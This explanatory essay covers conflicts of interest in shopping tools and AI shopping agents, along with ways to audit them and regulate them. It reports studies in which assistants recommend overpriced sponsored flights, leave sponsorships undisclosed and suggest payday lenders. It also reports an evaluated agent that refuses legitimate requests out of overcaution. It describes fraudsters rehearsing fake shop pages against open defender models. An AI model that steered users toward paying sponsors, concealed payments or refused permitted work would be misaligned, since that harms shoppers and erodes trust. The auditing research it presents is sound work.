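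Technical design can protect browsing history more reliably than a privacy policy. Browser blocklists can work without sending the provider a page's full address, and Review Checker hid shoppers' identities from Mozilla. A company can't sell browsing history it never received, even if it later changes owners or runs short of money.

### Adblock Plus and payment by advertisers

Palant created Adblock Plus, a browser extension that blocks adverts. Since 2011 it has by default let through adverts that meet the criteria of a programme called Acceptable Ads, which cover matters such as size, placement and labelling. Eyeo, the German company behind the extension, charges the largest participants a fee, usually 30% of the extra revenue they gain from the programme. In 2015 the *Financial Times* reported that Google, Microsoft and Amazon were among the companies paying.

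This model has reasonable arguments in its favour. Eyeo discloses that it charges large companies, publishes the criteria and lets users block the approved adverts too. It says most participants pay nothing. The fees support a free tool, and since 2017 a separate committee has controlled the criteria. The programme also gives advertisers a reason to make adverts less annoying, which they would not have if the extension blocked every advert. In 2018 Germany's highest civil court rejected a claim by the publisher Axel Springer that the business was unfair competition.

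The objection is that Eyeo earns more when more adverts get through, and many people never change a default setting. Strict enforcement could cost Eyeo millions if the advert comes from a large advertising network, but nothing if it comes from a small website. Public criteria make favouritism easier to detect because outsiders can check an advert against the rules.

Adblock Plus's choice of criteria may matter more to shoppers than favouritism. An advert can be small, quiet and clearly labelled and still promote overpriced headphones. In the CAVEAT benchmark of shopping agents, clearly labelled sponsored placement did more harm than any other single steering method. Adblock Plus can keep its promise to remove intrusive adverts without protecting anyone from that kind of steering.

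### What each source of money rewards

These cases show how a conflict can arise, but not how common conflicts are, because journalists and lawyers pursue hidden commissions and have little reason to document an extension that saves people $5. Honey surely found working codes for many people, and counting disappointed users could not show whether it helped its users on balance. But some tools may have undiscovered conflicts. A better estimate would require a random sample of shopping tools and a comparison of what people paid with and without them.

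| Source of money | What it rewards | What the shopper can see |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliate commissions | Claiming sales and favouring shops that pay | A coupon, but not the commission or the missing codes |
| Sales of browsing data | Collecting more data and keeping it longer | Usually nothing |
| Fees from the companies being filtered | Lenient treatment of large payers | The rules, if public, but not each payer's terms |
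| Adverts chosen by the tool's own grades | Generous grades | The label on the advert |
| Subscriptions | Renewals, which frequent warnings may encourage | The price |

An incentive doesn't prove misconduct, because a company may resist it to protect its reputation. Affiliate income can even support a shopper's interests if every shop pays the same commission and the tool ignores commission when ranking offers. The danger is greatest when the shopper can't check the result. Someone who gets a 5% discount can't tell that a 20% code existed, and someone who reads a grade for a product's reviews can't tell how many were fake. An AI assistant that carries adverts has a similar conflict, and a conversation gives it more ways to favour advertisers than a coupon box does.

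Charging the shopper removes some of these conflicts, but the tool then needs many paying subscribers. If a company like Fakespot had 13 staff who cost $150,000 each, it would need $1.95 million a year for salaries alone, or 195,000 subscribers paying $10 a year. Mozilla could have had far more users than that and still found too few willing to pay, especially with free rivals available.

Paying for a product doesn't guarantee the company's loyalty either. Many of Avast's customers had paid for its antivirus software, and the FTC later invited them to claim refunds from the settlement. A company can charge its users and also sell their data if no one can check.

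## How a defender's loyalty can be tested and enforced

Exposing what Avast did with its users' browsing records took a software developer and two news outlets. Bias in an AI assistant may be even harder to expose, because the assistant can give every user a different answer and a plausible reason for it.

### What models do when a company has a favourite

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models from seven families, mostly as assistants on a flight-booking site. The site instructed the assistant to favour airlines that paid the site a commission, but left the decision to the model. The researchers picked the sponsored airlines at random in each trial and made their flights much more expensive, so the model had to choose between saving the customer money and earning the site a commission. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting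 and type of customer. In two further tests, the models acted as a homework helper and as an adviser to someone in financial trouble.

| Situation | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal flights, the sponsored one almost twice the price | Recommending the sponsored flight | 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time |
| Customer asks to book with an unsponsored airline | Bringing up a sponsored flight | Every model did so sometimes, Grok 4.1 Fast every time |
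| Model describes both flights | Describing the sponsored one more favourably | 0% to 4% for Claude 4.5 Opus, 93% to 97% for Grok 4.1 Fast |
| Model mentions a sponsored flight | Not disclosing the sponsorship | 65% on average |
| The sponsored flight costs more | Leaving out the price | 21% on average |
| Pupil asks for help with a maths problem | Solving it but also promoting a paid study service | 0% for GPT-5.1, 47% for Grok 4.1 Fast |
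| Person in financial trouble asks for advice | Suggesting a sponsored payday lender | At least 60% for nine of ten models, 0% to 1% for Claude 4.5 Opus |

A model can pass one test of loyalty and fail another. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested the payday lender and recommended the overpriced flight only 28% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-5.1 and 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast. But when Claude mentioned a sponsored flight, it hardly ever disclosed the sponsorship. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers by any model, so a fact-checker would have missed both the bad recommendations and the missing disclosures.

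Wu and colleagues also told some models to act only in the customer's interest. Most then recommended sponsored flights less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended them more often, frequently over 90% of the time. A company's assurance that it has instructed its assistant to be loyal is therefore weak evidence that the assistant is loyal.

Shoppers may have more success with their own instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a thirty-token instruction from the user (roughly two dozen words) removed every model's preference for sponsored products, except harmful ones such as the loans.

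The study has limits. Newer models have replaced the ones it tested, and another AI model, GPT-4o, rated how favourably each answer described a flight. The researchers also wrote the commercial instructions themselves, so the rates measure how models respond to such instructions, not how many real assistants have them.

### How assistants earn money from shopping

OpenAI now shows adverts in ChatGPT. According to the marketing company Goodie, they appear below the answer, and OpenAI's head of advertising solutions describes its principles as "answer independence, privacy, and user control". When OpenAI launched checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that sellers would pay a fee on each purchase and that the fee would not affect product results.

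Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, announced a shopping hub called Universal Cart in May 2026. The hub lets agents recommend products, according to Owens and Law's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (2026). Payment companies also have a stake in AI shopping. Stripe and PayPal are building services with OpenAI and Google, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard*.

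Amazon combined its shopping agents into Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. The agent uses a customer's shopping history to recommend products and can buy from other retailers without the customer leaving Amazon's app. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy paper (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), points out that Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products or its advertisers' products against the alternatives.

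Wu and colleagues told models to promote sponsors inside their answers, which OpenAI says it doesn't do. Their results are therefore not evidence that ChatGPT's adverts bias its recommendations. But they do show how easily a company could mix advertising into answers, since a short passage in the assistant's instructions was enough. Users can't read those instructions, so they need another way to check whether an assistant is favouring sponsors.

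### Testing whether payment changes the answer

An auditor can send an assistant pairs of requests that are identical except for who profits. An outsider doesn't decide which sellers pay the assistant's maker, but the auditor could become a seller itself. It could open two small shops that offer the same headphones with the same price and delivery time, and enrol one in the assistant's advertising or commission programme. Swapping the shops' roles halfway through would cancel out any preference for one shop's name or web page.

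Suppose the auditor makes 400 requests and the assistant recommends the paying shop in 228 of them, or 57%. If payment made no difference, the expected share would be 50%. With p as the observed share and n as the number of requests, the 95% confidence interval is approximately:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.57 ± 1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43/400) = 0.57 ± 0.049

With 400 requests, a result of 57% has an interval from 52% to 62%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 100 requests, the interval would run from 47% to 67%, and the auditor couldn't rule out a neutral assistant. If the true share is 57%, a test with 400 requests has about an 80% chance of detecting the bias.

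The formula assumes the requests are independent. Asking about one pair of headphones 400 times from one account would mostly show how the assistant treats that pair. The auditor should spread the requests over many products, accounts and days, and will need more requests if answers about the same product tend to agree. It should also publish its plan in advance. Otherwise it could run 20 tests on a neutral assistant and report the one that looked biased by chance.

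Favouring one of two identical offers costs the shopper nothing, so a second test should measure how much the assistant's bias could cost. The auditor can raise the paying shop's price until the assistant recommends that shop only half the time, the method Buecheler and colleagues used to measure the dollar value of sales claims. If that happens at $86 when the other shop charges $80, the assistant is giving the payment the same weight as $6 of the shopper's money.

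Some of these tests should end in a real purchase, because an agent can recommend a product fairly and still accept a pre-ticked protection plan at checkout. Only the delivered parcel shows whether the agent bought the right product model.

### Planting good products, fake shops and honest shops

An agent can be free of commercial bias and still protect its user badly. To measure protection, the auditor needs products and shops whose quality it already knows. A consumer organisation that has tested a dozen pairs of headphones could give the agent a request that one pair clearly meets best. It could then plant fake reviews and fake shops among honest ones, preferably in a sealed copy of a marketplace, where they can't mislead real shoppers.

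Suppose a defender checks 100 fake shops and 300 honest new ones. It catches 82 of the fakes and wrongly flags nine of the honest shops.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 82% | 73% to 88% |
| False positive rate | 3% | 1.6% to 5.6% |

Small differences within the second interval have large consequences. If 2% of the shops that users visit are fake, a false positive rate of 1.6% would make about half of the warnings correct, while a rate of 5.6% would make fewer than a quarter correct. An auditor therefore needs to test the defender on many more honest shops than fake ones, including new shops and shops whose owners write in a second language. The auditor should also compare false positive rates for shops that pay the defender's maker and shops that don't, because a defender that warns mainly about shops that don't pay could steer shoppers without recommending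 anything.

*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) is a first attempt at a loyalty test. Greenwood wrote 47 scenarios for a Stanford research project and ran them on GPT-4o mini, an old, small model. The model received a contract listing its duties and a file of what its user had authorised, such as purchases of up to $200 from approved shops. It always gave the user a chance to confirm before a purchase. A second AI model judged the responses and passed GPT-4o mini on 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones.

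In all seven failures, the agent refused a legitimate request. It wouldn't estimate the price of a 2018 Honda Civic or recommend a restaurant, because it treated its list of approved shops as a limit on everything it did. Because an agent that refuses too much never betrays its user, it would get a perfect score on a test that counted only betrayals.

Only three of the 47 scenarios contained a payment that might have influenced the agent. It passed all three, but with so few cases its true pass rate could be as low as about 30%. An earlier version of the test counted scenarios without such a payment as passes, which made the agent look much more thoroughly tested than it was.

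### What a test from outside can miss

A black-box test, which examines only a system's inputs and outputs, is poor at finding rare steering. If an assistant favours a sponsor in one request out of 1,000, an auditor who makes 400 requests has a 67% chance of seeing no case. Even if all 400 results are clean, the assistant could still be steering up to about 0.75% of requests, or 7,500 in every million.

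Steering can also depend on the user. In Wu and colleagues' flight test, models recommended the expensive sponsored flight 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% of the time to customers who seemed poor. An auditor using only accounts with no history would miss such differences. A company could also detect the auditor's accounts and treat them better, as Honey allegedly did with testers. Volunteers who share real shopping conversations would make this harder, but they would give up some privacy.

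Other kinds of disloyalty don't affect the agent's answers. Test purchases would not have shown that Avast's subsidiary was selling browsing records. An outsider also can't easily tell a disloyal agent from a careless one, since both may stop searching at the first acceptable pair of headphones.

Access to internal material would help with each of these problems:

- The assistant's instructions would show whether the company had asked it to favour anyone. The auditor could delete the relevant lines and repeat the test to measure their effect.
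- Contracts would show who pays, how much, and whether a partner can restrict what the shopper sees, as shops allegedly did with Honey's discount codes.
- Logs would let the auditor search millions of real purchases for steering that is rare or aimed at particular people.

An auditor can't rely on an agent's instructions alone, because a company can train a preference into the model instead of writing it down. Wu and colleagues mention this possibility and activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs. Logs may also show which product the agent chose but not the better ones it never looked at. An auditor with access should therefore still run the paired tests.

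### Who should audit

Consumer groups are good at buying and testing products, and shoppers already know some of their names. In late 2025, Consumer Reports and two partners exposed secret pricing experiments at the grocery delivery company Instacart. Groundwork Collaborative, one of the partners, claims in *NEW OP-ED* that their report forced Instacart to stop the experiments. But consumer groups can't compel companies to hand over logs or contracts, and they may have conflicts of interest. Consumer Reports runs an agent service called Permission Slip and plans to develop prototype shopping agents, so it could end up grading its competitors. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Visa took part in a workshop described in Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers*. Their knowledge is useful for designing a test, but they shouldn't decide what counts as passing it.

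Regulators can compel a company to hand over documents and can punish it for lying, but they are slow. The FTC's order against Avast came four years after the exposure, and an AI assistant could go through many versions in that time.

Academics publish their methods, so others can repeat the work. But they often test a model directly instead of the finished product, which may give the model different instructions. The model may also be out of date by the time the paper appears. Academics also depend on industry for some resources. Google supplied credits for the Gemini tests in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, and a Meta programme supported the research.

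A rival agent could check every purchase, which no human auditor can do. Before paying, a shopper might ask the rival whether a pair of headphones is cheaper elsewhere. The rival has a motive to find fault, but the shopper can verify a lower price without trusting it. This check works less well for questions of taste, or when both agents earn commission from the same shops.

A defender's maker has the best access to it but also the strongest reason to find no disloyalty. The maker's tests are still useful because it can run them before each update, but outsiders should be able to repeat them.

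The most sensible arrangement combines several of these. Consumer groups and academics could run frequent tests from outside, and a regulator could demand the logs and contracts when those tests find something suspicious. Neither the maker nor its rivals should choose the auditor, because otherwise an auditor could win business by being lenient.

### Open models and attackers who rehearse

Anyone can download and run an open model. This makes an audit much cheaper, because the auditor can repeat a request 10,000 times on its own computer. The auditor also knows that the company hasn't switched models halfway through. If the defender runs on the shopper's device, it can also work without sending browsing history to its maker. However, the small open model in the CAVEAT benchmark shopped much less well than the best commercial models, so shoppers who choose a local model for privacy may end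 up with worse purchases.

Fraudsters can also download the model and test their pages on it. Suppose a defender catches 90% of fake shops, and each rewritten version of a page has an independent 10% chance of getting through. A fraudster who tries 22 versions then has a 90% chance of finding at least one that works, and a language model can write them in minutes. A company that runs the defender on its own servers might notice somebody submitting 22 versions of the same shop, but it can't detect tests run on a fraudster's laptop.

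Keeping the model closed only slows this down. It helps more to combine an open model with evidence that rewriting a page can't change, such as other shoppers' fraud reports.

The case for openness is strongest for a defender's commercial arrangements. Publishing who pays the defender's maker, and how payment affects rankings, helps shoppers and auditors but reveals almost nothing about how to pass a fraud check. The check's exact thresholds are more useful to fraudsters, so the maker could show them to an independent auditor in confidence.

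### Proposals for a duty of loyalty

Van Loo (2026), in *Consumer Agents*, traces the lack of loyal shopping tools to the 1930s, when American lawmakers gave legal support to third parties that help workers and investors, such as unions and stockbrokers, while consumer law dealt only with the buyer and the seller. Van Loo proposes that the law should now remove the barriers that keep shoppers' agents out of markets and make sure those agents are loyal.

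An agent's loyalty depends partly on its access to marketplaces. An agent that needs a marketplace's permission to operate has a reason not to upset the marketplace, and one that spends heavily on getting around technical barriers needs more income, perhaps from commissions. Winning access for agents, the issue in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, could therefore make loyalty easier to maintain, although it wouldn't guarantee it.

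Van Loo doubts that disclosing commissions is enough. People sometimes trust an adviser more after a disclosure, because they take it as a sign of honesty, and knowing that a commission exists doesn't reveal whether the advice is good. The e-book experiment supports this doubt, as labels on sponsored titles had no clear effect on what people chose.

Other trades have stricter rules. Insurance brokers in most American states must act with reasonable care and skill, many mortgage brokers must put their clients' interests first, and a 1974 law bans unearned kickbacks in home sales. Such rules exist partly because people misjudge whom an intermediary represents. In a survey from 1979 and 1980, 72% of home buyers wrongly believed a broker working for the seller represented them. Van Loo acknowledges that these duties apply only in some markets and states and are hard to enforce.

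Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to make companies that develop and deploy agents fiduciaries, required to put the user's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. The duty would fall on companies because software has no money to pay damages. Companies would have to disclose commercial ties, avoid steering users towards partners against the users' interests, limit their use of personal data and get consent before high-stakes actions. The proposal would start with health care and finance, so it might not cover agents that buy ordinary goods, such as headphones, until later.

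Consumer Reports is working on a voluntary "Loyal Agent" trustmark. According to Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents*, workshop participants disagreed about whether a loyal agent must actively advance the user's interests or only avoid harm, and whether loyalty should have three grades or be a yes-or-no judgement. They also considered whether Consumer Reports or a new professional body should award the mark. A trustmark could arrive sooner than a law, but the makers of the worst agents are unlikely to apply for the mark.

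### Objections to fiduciary duties

One objection is that nobody can specify the user's best interest precisely enough. Owens and Law reply that if AI companies don't understand their systems well enough to make them act in good faith, that is a reason not to release them, rather than a reason not to regulate them. This addresses companies that say they don't understand their models, but it doesn't determine which headphones are best for a user when none are best on every criterion. A narrower rule that payment must not affect recommendations would avoid that question, and an auditor could use paired requests to test compliance.

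*AI Agents are not ready* points out that the law of agency assumes one agent serving one principal, but the companies that train, host and adapt a model, and those that supply its tools, all influence what it does. If a shopping agent built by one company on another's model favours a sponsor, each company may blame the other. A law could make the company that offers the agent to the shopper responsible and let it recover its losses from suppliers. This would be simple for the shopper, but it would burden small developers, who can't inspect the models they rent.

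Desai (2026) argues that good software design can address some concerns about agents better than rules written for people. For instance, a payment system that blocks any payment over $100 protects a shopper more reliably than a right to sue afterwards. But it can't detect whether an agent chose a $90 pair of headphones because they were the best or because the seller paid.

A strict duty of loyalty would rule out some of the advertising and profiling that pay for free assistants, and makers might charge users instead. Mozilla's failure to find a sustainable model for Fakespot suggests this could be difficult, and people who can't afford a subscription might lose their defender.

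### The law in late 2026

The United States has no federal law that specifically requires an AI shopping agent to be loyal. The main proposal is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026. It went to the Senate's commerce committee, and there is no sign that Congress had passed it by early December.

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would require platforms with more than 50 million American customers to admit agents whose makers have registered with the FTC. In return, an agent could not benefit itself "to the detriment of the user" or use the user's data for advertising. Users could not waive these protections, even by accepting an agent's terms of service. The agent would also have to keep records of its actions and show them to the user on request. Researchers would have no right to see these records, but users could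 share them with an auditor.

The draft lets the FTC recognise independent bodies to certify agents. It bars certifiers from getting most of their revenue from any single agent company or large platform. However, a certifier that got 30% of its revenue from each of three AI companies would comply, even though it depended on the industry for 90% of its income. This matters because the FTC would presume that a certified agent complied with its duties unless someone proved otherwise.

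The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill does not settle who pays when an agent misunderstands a request or follows an instruction hidden in a web page. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* adds that the necessary technical standards did not exist when the draft appeared.

Until Congress acts, American shoppers must rely on general consumer law. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its guidelines call for anyone who endorses a product to disclose payments that might affect their credibility. Genasci Smith and colleagues think these guidelines should in theory cover agents but say it is unclear how regulators will apply them. The 2024 FTC cases they cite involved exaggerated claims about AI, such as DoNotPay's for its "AI lawyer", rather than agents that secretly favoured a partner. A company that falsely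 promised to keep adverts from influencing its answers would be closer to those cases, so a public promise gives regulators something to enforce.

In the European Union, the Digital Markets Act bans designated large platforms from favouring their own products. The AI Act sorts systems by their intended use, and Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that this misses harms users can't observe, such as an agent's preference for sellers that pay commission. In Britain, ordinary consumer law covers agents' conduct but doesn't make every agent's maker a fiduciary.

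A company can also accept a duty of loyalty in its contract with the user. Some companies that sell software to law firms already promise to act as the firm's confidential agent, because the firm could otherwise lose the legal protection for its conversations with clients. Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found no such promise, even to paying subscribers. Consumer Reports rules out a fiduciary relationship with users in its own user agreement.
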